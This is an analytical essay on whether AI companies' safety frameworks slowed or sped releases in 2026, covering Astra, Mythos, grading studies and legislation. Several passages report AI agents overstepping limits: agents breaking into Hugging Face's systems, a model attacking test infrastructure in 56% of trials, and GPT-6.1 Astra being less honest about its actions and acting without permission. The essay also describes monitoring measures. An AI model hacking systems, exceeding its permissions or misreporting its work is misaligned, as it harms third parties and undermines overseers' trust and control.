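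OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is the best candidate for a case in which a safety framework slowed a company down. However, the framework's effect is hard to separate from that of an accident that happened at nearly the same time.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing any research work in which they could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Reuters reporter Seetharaman attributes the pause to the break-in, in which Astra played no part. A company whose software has just hacked another business has many reasons to pause and fix the problem, even without a safety framework.

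The framework's own effect is easier to see from 7 August, when the possible Critical rating led OpenAI to expand its testing and pause some internal work, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day. OpenAI had already been monitoring its advanced models' tool use during training and testing, and it now extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. Under the new system, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the work if they can't.

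OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

The length of the delay is less clear. Astra came out twenty-seven days after the announcement of 7 August, but OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish the model anyway, and outsiders don't know when it had meant to release it. Some training also continued on a smaller scale throughout.

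The model that customers received may have changed more than its release date did. OpenAI built a test around the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With its safeguards switched off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security, which is a real burden on paying customers.

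The accident started the slowdown, and the framework probably lengthened it. OpenAI's leaders had to apply the framework's label publicly, and doing so brought its requirements into force. The added delay could have been anything from a few days to several weeks.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because its hacking ability had increased sharply. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The danger was real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

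Anthropic's framework doesn't seem to have required it to withhold the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect on 2 April. The thresholds in the current version cover known and new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. There is no threshold for hacking, and the changelog lists no removal of one since February. Anthropic appears to have withheld the model because it thought doing so was right, good for business, or both.

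The most famous case of an AI company holding back a model is weak evidence that safety frameworks restrain releases, and much better evidence that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it to. A supporter of frameworks might reply that years of working under one had taught Anthropic's staff to ask whether a model was too dangerous to release, which is plausible but very hard to test. A skeptic could answer that withholding a model for being too powerful is excellent advertising, much as Remmelt Ellen argued about teams that measure dangerous abilities.

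Because of the restriction, Anthropic kept its strongest class of model off general sale for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, so customers who ask for something risky get a less capable answer. Unlike a delay, this limit lasts as long as Anthropic keeps the safeguards.

Here the framework may have required part of the precaution. Anthropic's policy commits the company to maintaining its screening programs, or classifiers, against chemical and biological weapons. The policy makes no such commitment about hacking, so any screening for that was again Anthropic's choice. But the company already had experience with classifiers because it had built them to satisfy an earlier version of the policy.

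Fable 5 also shows why it can be hard to tell whether a safeguard delays a release. The wait for safeguards delayed the model if Anthropic would otherwise have sold it unprotected in April, but the safeguards brought the release forward by several months if Anthropic would otherwise have withheld it until the autumn. The second possibility is at least as likely, since Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview though no rule required it to. Releasing a model sooner with safeguards could still be a good trade for the public.

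### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was also less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

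OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It is uncertain whether that bar came from the Preparedness Framework, which has no threshold for dishonesty. The framework does require protection against a model taking unauthorized actions on its own, but only once the model is dangerous enough at hacking, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This requirement very likely applied to Astra, because OpenAI had rated its predecessor Critical. The requirement would be harder to meet for a model that oversteps its instructions more often.

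Even so, OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient protection. It could have added more monitoring and released the model, or cancelled it without consulting the framework. There were also ordinary commercial reasons to cancel it. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts doesn't want one that misreports what it did, and OpenAI had just spent a summer dealing with the consequences of agents that ignored limits. Car companies have no policy on catastrophic risk, yet they cancel cars that perform badly in tests.

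OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model but continued development and lost little time. It released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade. Zeff reports that OpenAI intended to focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable.

### How well are the frameworks written?

A weakly worded framework does less to bind the company that wrote it. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%, if nothing could be improved. Commitments that said "we will" scored higher than those that said "we may". One researcher did the initial grading for most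 of the criteria and another did the rest, then two more checked that the companies had been graded consistently.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision from the existing frameworks on each criterion. That company would score 54%.

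| Part of the framework | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has by far the largest gap, which suggests that many companies could improve there by copying one another. They have less to copy in setting limits, because no company has done that well.

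Most of the twelve companies explain fairly clearly how they decide whether to go ahead, and ten scored at least 50% on this. They are much vaguer about what would oblige them not to. The highest score for committing to halt development when safeguards fall short was 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. No company put a meaningful number on how well its safeguards against misuse must work, for example by requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model succeed.

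There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the scores. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, had attacked Anthropic's policy in 2023 and was the lead author of the standard on which the criteria are based. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check it. Some of their judgments are still debatable. They gave xAI half marks for a sentence saying it "may" shut a system down, while METR had concluded that xAI gave no conditions for halting development.

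The study also gave its highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which still contained the promise to pause and is no longer in force.

The grades measure only what companies wrote. A company might be strict in private and say little in public, or publish good rules and ignore them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies develop their own methods than for letting outsiders hold them to account. Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether the frameworks slow releases. When a rule could justify either releasing a model or withholding it, nobody can tell from the company's decision whether the rule influenced it.

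### Do companies keep their promises?

Researchers have examined compliance most systematically for an older set of promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and help people recognize AI-generated content. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on its public disclosures.

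OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. The average for that was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

Some of those zeros probably reflect secrecy, because a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. But a promise kept in secret doesn't reassure people who have learned to be suspicious, and rivals can't copy it. The commitments also required little that would slow a company down. None of them required a company to stop training a dangerous model, so even perfect compliance would be little evidence that they had slowed development.

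No comparable study exists for the newer frameworks. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the evidence on how well such practices work in practice as still limited. One obstacle is that companies control most of the information about their own tests, safeguards and near misses.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The fine is small compared with the revenue at stake in a major release, but a public finding that a company broke its safety rules could do more damage. The law may therefore improve compliance, though perhaps by encouraging developers to promise less, which is the simplest way to avoid such a finding. A developer can't easily violate a rule that it "may consider" additional safeguards "as appropriate". OpenAI now publishes a separate document for its legal obligations, which it describes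 as applying relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Having two documents could leave the company freer to set ambitious rules in the Preparedness Framework, or make it easier to treat those rules as optional.

### A fast industry with frameworks

The recorded delays lasted weeks or months, and in the longest one the framework apparently didn't require the company to do anything. The Astra case suggests that a framework can add to a slowdown when a model crosses a threshold that the company can't plausibly explain away. Showing that a framework can do more would take a company stopping for a long time, at great expense, while its rivals went ahead, and no company has done that.

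The public record probably omits some cases where frameworks restrained companies and some where they didn't. A company has no reason to announce that it dropped a risky experiment because the experiment would never pass the tests, or that it interpreted an ambiguous result generously. Companies also choose how to explain the delays they do announce. Attributing a delay to safety sounds better than admitting that the product wasn't finished, and a framework makes the safety explanation more convincing.

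But frameworks that do little to slow releases don't necessarily speed them up. AI has advanced extraordinarily fast since 2023, and nearly all the leading American developers have had frameworks for much of that time. This doesn't show that the frameworks helped, because the boom began before they existed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and investors were already putting large sums into AI when Anthropic published the first framework ten months later.

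Fast progress may also lead companies to write frameworks. A company has little reason to write rules about models that could break into power stations until it expects to build such a model. The companies progressing fastest would be the most likely to have frameworks even if the documents had no effect, just as counties with the worst drug problems may be the most likely to open needle exchanges. Alibaba and DeepSeek have kept building more capable models without publishing frameworks.

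Even a longer list of delays would not show that frameworks slow the industry overall. Suppose a framework requires a company to test each model for three extra weeks, but also helps it raise money for a data center that brings the next model forward by six months. Anyone who looked only at release decisions would count the delay but miss the speedup.

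## Have safety frameworks won AI companies customers, staff, capital or lighter rules?

A safety framework can speed up the next model only if somebody responds to it, such as an investor who buys shares, an engineer who accepts a job, or an official who decides that no further rules are needed. The weakest evidence of such responses is a statement of motive, in which people explain their own or others' choices. A correlation is stronger evidence. It shows that companies known for safety do better with some audience, though perhaps for other reasons. The strongest evidence is an effect measured by a comparison that rules out those other reasons, as the survey experiments on voters tried to do. Most of the evidence on AI frameworks consists of statements of motive and correlations.

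### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026 and first sold shares to the public in November. American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful there than in a blog post. But companies also tend to list every risk their lawyers can think of, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't mean the company expects it to come true.

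Anthropic presented safety partly as its purpose and partly as an expense. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026), a Reuters article on the prospectus, calls the pitch a paradox because Anthropic argues that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, yet more powerful AI is also more likely to do dangerous things. Risk warnings fill nearly a third of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages, more than twice the space given to describing the business. In them, Anthropic says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

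Safeguards have delayed an AI company's work at least once. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pre-training a new model while it strengthened its protections against theft. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so this delayed building the model as well as selling it. Anthropic's framework has always covered theft, but the company also has an obvious commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing a model that costs many millions of dollars to train.

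*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz is an AI blogger who often criticizes Anthropic for doing too little about the risk of extinction. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't seem to believe that expensive precautions attract shareholders, or it would have advertised them.

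Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares ended their first day 17% above the offering price, although American stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

This is a correlation between a well-known safety policy and a great deal of money, and the money has simpler explanations, such as Anthropic's revenue, which grew 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, although xAI's framework scored only 16% in the grading by Stelling and colleagues. Many SpaceX investors were presumably paying for rockets and satellites, so the comparison is loose, but a company can evidently raise a similar sum without a well-regarded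 framework.

Shareholders who valued Anthropic's framework would presumably want some way to enforce it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out who at an AI company can insist on a delay that makes it miss a revenue target. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment of a model's risks is good enough. The company's oversight trust can elect most of the board, but outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking, that might mean shares worth about $200 billion, so few investors can have bought shares to gain the power to make Anthropic keep its promises.

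Sharma also suggests that a company's finance chief should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, enough to survive such a delay. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, which it would still have to pay for during a pause. Its 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop would be much harder to keep now. Investors' money can therefore speed up a company both by paying for data centers and by creating a need for revenue to keep paying for them.

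### What customers pay for

Amodei says customers sometimes respond to a responsible practice much as recruits do, but he gives no figures. Anthropic's sales in the summer of 2026 suggest that many customers care more about how good the models are. Mowshowitz considers 45% growth in three months disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He attributes the weak growth to a period when its models were less useful compared with its competitors', and writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

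Customers bought Astra even though OpenAI had publicly given it the highest danger rating in its framework. The accompanying safeguards may have reassured some of them, but a buyer who only wanted the most capable model would have bought it too.

Anthropic lost the federal government as a customer by refusing to let it use the company's models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The Defense Department also labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the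 full appeals court to rehear the case.

The restrictions came from Anthropic's rules about how customers may use its models, not from its framework for dangerous capabilities. Still, this is better evidence than most statements of motive, because the customer itself gave the reason for leaving. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that other customers may delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal may also have won it some customers, but a company would not mention them in a list of risks.

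### Why engineers join

Amodei's account of candidates who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice is secondhand evidence of their motives. New hires have a reason to flatter their chief executive, and he probably hears less from candidates who turned him down. He also refers to responsible practices in general, so some candidates may have been thinking of a research program or a refusal to work on certain weapons instead of the framework.

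Some independent evidence suggests that Anthropic is good at attracting staff. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly eleven to one.

These ratios are only correlational and could have several causes. A small company that is hiring quickly usually gains more people from a large one than it loses to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, so having one can't explain why people left them for Anthropic, although having a stronger one might. Pay matters too. The media scholar Dave Karpf mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs paying around $400,000 (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

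A framework might also stop appealing to the people most likely to care about it. In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, urged people who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies. If many left and blamed weakened promises, that would be good evidence that the original promises had helped to recruit them.

### Trust among the public

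Most Americans don't trust AI companies, with or without frameworks. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Slightly more, 62%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

Trust might have been lower still if the companies had published nothing. Surveys by Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Most of the frameworks appeared during those years, so normalization could explain the rise. But the question covered every business that uses AI, including banks and shops. Most respondents had probably never heard of a frontier safety framework, and many more had used a chatbot than had heard of one.

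Both surveys also came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A framework might reassure people less after a well-publicized accident at a company that has one.

### When lawmakers copy a framework

Officials have responded to frameworks more visibly than anyone else. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any significant change. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. But each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards,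 and SB 53 doesn't require it to stop if the safeguards fall short.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, requires more of companies that sign its safety chapter. They must address the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. They must also write a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This resembles the promise companies made in Seoul, and each company again decides what counts as acceptable.

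Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on everyone who sells such models in Europe. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies, and it brings written regulatory benefits. The European Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Act requires the Commission to consider their commitments when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Meta refused to sign despite these benefits.

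Both sets of rules fit Paul Christiano's expectation that voluntary practice would make regulation easier, since officials now require a kind of document that AI companies invented. The resemblance is good evidence that frameworks influenced the rules' content, but much weaker evidence about whether lawmakers would otherwise have passed stricter rules, milder ones or none.

Amodei makes a stronger claim in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when regulating AI was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. This is Amodei's own account of his company's motives, but if it is accurate, a company with a framework helped to bring about a law and was not the reason for its weakness.

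Anthropic responded to the new legal duties partly by writing a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it now lists alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin complains that it is weaker than the original and has no binding rules for models the company uses only internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft included federal preemption, meaning that national law would override state law. Critics saw a danger that a weak federal law could leave lawmakers with little interest in passing a stronger one, similar to the danger Siméon Campos had warned of in 2023 about voluntary rules.

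| | What the company must do | Who can stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Nobody, under this law |
| The EU's AI Act and Code | Assess and reduce the risks; signatories continue only if they judge the risk acceptable | The European Commission |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Let outside evaluators check its models and practices | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

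Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, only the Commerce Department could have blocked a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department would have had to persuade a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

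Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

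The draft took its figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company has to assess and write about. In the draft, they were part of what the government had to prove. They are far lower than the figures in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The requirement that the risk be imminent was a bigger obstacle for the government. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because it *couldn't rule out* a dangerous level of ability, but a government lawyer with only that evidence would probably have lost in court. The draft would therefore have required more proof of danger from the government than OpenAI's framework requires from the company's safety staff.

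The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. It would not have overridden child safety or civil rights laws. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could not have set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

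The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would override state laws much as Anthropic's draft would. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), their June draft limited the override to three years. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But he considers Anthropic's draft much weaker overall, and he finds its timing especially hard to excuse. Politicians cared less about AI safety when Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill, but by October, after a summer of accidents, stronger state laws were imminent. In Egorov and Harstad's model, an industry gains most by offering a milder alternative at such a moment.

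### Cimino's defense and Mowshowitz's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly defended the draft bill. He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) answered him point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that a company shows what it is asking for when it circulates a bill, so Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he found unacceptable.

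They also disagreed about overriding state laws. Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft's wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz accepted that the revision would be an improvement, but objected that the draft wasn't a very strong standard and so didn't meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state laws.

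The sharpest disagreement was about blocking models. Cimino compared the court procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and argued that officials might abuse a power to halt models. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks the comparison fails because losing control of an AI system could be permanent. He thinks the government should therefore be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterward. He says the government had already done this with Claude Fable 5, without any formal procedure, and had damaged relations with American allies.

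The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to accept, but weaker evidence that a framework gives a company influence over lawmakers. Hashim describes Anthropic's long-standing strategy as leading in AI to earn "a seat at the table in Washington", but members of Congress would probably consult a company of its size even without a framework.

Anthropic's reputation for safety didn't protect the draft bill from criticism either. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive, and Anthropic promised changes within days of the leak. Amodei later conceded to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Some of the anger came from people who had expected more of a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

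### From stopping rules to speed limits

Amodei was asking for slower progress while the draft was circulating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to the evaluator plan.

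In Part 2, published in November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.
- Further rules would govern the pace of the most advanced AI.

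He still considers stopping AI development impossible and undesirable.

A typical framework lets a company go as fast as it likes provided that its safeguards keep up, whereas a speed limit would hold the company back even if every test went well. In the drug policy formula, a speed limit would restrain the amount of activity as well as the harm per unit, as critics of frameworks have always wanted.

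It is unclear how much Anthropic would give up before such a law exists. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also finds that its business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic warns it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic is asking for a limit on something it tells investors it needs. The request may still be sincere, because a company can want a limit that applies to everyone and still race until there is one.

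Karpf objects to letting the companies set the pace. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He is particularly skeptical of embedded evaluators. Banks accept government supervisors in their offices because they are legally required to and face large fines if they refuse, whereas an AI company could withdraw its invitation to evaluators. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He thinks they would depend on the AI companies if the companies paid them well, and would eventually apply for jobs there if somebody else paid them a fifth of what the employees beside them earn. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

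The problem of pay would remain under any law that didn't settle who funds the evaluators and how well. Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits the September essay better than the November one, which proposes legislation. It is also hard to see why Altman and Musk would welcome a plan that helped only Anthropic. But the leaked draft, which appeared a month after Karpf's article, supports his charge. It would have let companies pay evaluators who had certified themselves, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

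In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) rejects all the AI companies' plans for how their technology should serve the public.

Christiano's side of the 2023 debate can point out that the head of the company with the oldest framework now wants a law stricter than any framework. Campos's side can answer that companies are still writing the first drafts of the rules, and that the draft Anthropic gave to Congress had no speed limit. It is also unclear whether frameworks caused the change. Hashim attributes the new political climate to a summer of AI accidents and warnings from employees, which may have done more than three years of published thresholds to make speed limits a serious proposal.

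### Investigations and political attacks

AI companies with safety frameworks have still been investigated. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

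Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-scoring frameworks in the study by Stelling and colleagues. If a good framework earned leniency from the FTC, they should have been among the last companies it subpoenaed. But they are also among the best-known sellers of AI, so the FTC had reason to investigate them first regardless of their frameworks.

A framework could even make an investigation easier. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't provide may be deceiving its customers, and a framework is a public record of such promises. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could do much more with its existing powers.

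Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is more than routine legal caution, because the company has already been in a dispute with the Pentagon. How much a company gains from officials by looking careful seems to depend heavily on who holds office. The European Commission offers signatories of its Code an easier way to comply, while the Trump administration treated Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions as a reason to call the company a security risk.

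## What would count as evidence that safety standards speed AI development?

An observation supports the claim that frameworks speed up AI only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of those probabilities divided by the second, and it determines how far the observation should move someone's opinion:

new odds = old odds × (probability if true ÷ probability if false)

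Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that frameworks speed up AI, or odds of 1 to 3. She then learns something that is four times as likely if they do as if they don't. Her odds become 4 to 3, or about a 57% chance. If what she learned were equally likely either way, her estimate should stay at 25%, however striking the information is.

### Evidence that fits both views

The fast growth of companies with frameworks is weak evidence that frameworks attract investors. These companies would probably grow fast whether frameworks attract investors or do nothing, because demand for AI was soaring before the first framework appeared and the leading companies were the most likely to write one. Someone who puts the chance of fast growth at 95% if frameworks attract investors and 90% if they do nothing gets a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which raises a 25% belief that frameworks attract investors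 to 26%.

The weakening of frameworks is harder to judge. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, one commitment at a time. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, deleted it or moved it out of the framework. A company has little reason to weaken a rule that doesn't constrain it, so someone who thinks frameworks slow companies down should expect much the same pattern as a critic who thinks the promises were empty.

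Zhu also checked whether each company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, identified every change. The accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. This slightly favors the critics, since a company that used its framework to look responsible would prefer to loosen it quietly. But these figures include changes that the accounts mentioned in general terms. The accounts completely omitted 33% of the weakenings and 30% of the strengthenings, which is a much smaller gap. Even if a company left out a change deliberately, that would show how it wanted to look, but not whether it had reassured anybody.

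### What the harm-reduction studies require

The disputes over naloxone and needle exchange were mostly about whether the data could support the conclusions. A study of AI frameworks would face the same objections, and its designers can prepare for them.

Researchers need to know when practice changed. Alexeev objected that the naloxone study had dated some laws wrongly, and the Massachusetts researchers did better by recording when pharmacies first supplied the drug. For a safety framework, the equivalent is the day staff began to follow it, which could be months before or after publication. Publication dates can be uncertain too. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed the text of a framework or a related document but kept the same label or web address.

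The evidence would also have to show that the measure changed what people did. A naloxone law can't affect drug use if nobody stocks naloxone, and a safety framework can't slow training if staff ignore it. The closest attempt for AI is by Wang, Huang and colleagues, who scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments, using 30 indicators and information public by the end of 2024. But a company that scores well may have behaved the same way before it signed. To show a change, somebody would need to score the same companies on the same indicators for 2022.

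Other people must be able to check the outcomes. Nobody could trace the Google search figures in the naloxone study. Andrew Gelman complained in *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* that the data and code weren't public, so one of his readers extracted the points from the published graphs. Zhu has released the framework texts, the coding and the scripts, so a skeptic can dispute any judgment.

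Finally, they need a comparison group and a record of earlier trends. Gelman counted 39 states that had widened access to naloxone between 2013 and 2015, and wanted to see each outcome plotted over time for all 50 states. One of his correspondents thought the comparison had "all the hallmarks of problematic pre-trends", meaning the states were already diverging before the laws. AI companies were probably also diverging before they had safety frameworks, since some were already releasing better models every few months and others had hardly started.

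### Twelve companies that watch one another

Thirty-nine states is a small sample for this kind of study, and twelve companies is a much smaller one. Suppose one company out of twelve adopts a framework, and its releases then speed up more than those of any of the other eleven. A permutation test calculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the framework had no effect. The researcher treats each company in turn as the adopter and recalculates the difference. Only the real adopter gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083.

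If only one of twelve companies adopts a safety standard, a permutation test can't produce a p-value below 1/12, or about 0.083, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. Collecting a thousand measurements from each company wouldn't help, because there would still be only twelve ways to choose the adopter. With two adopters there are 66 possible pairs, and the p-value could fall to 0.015. If all twelve adopt on the same day, there is only one way to choose them, so the test can't detect an effect.

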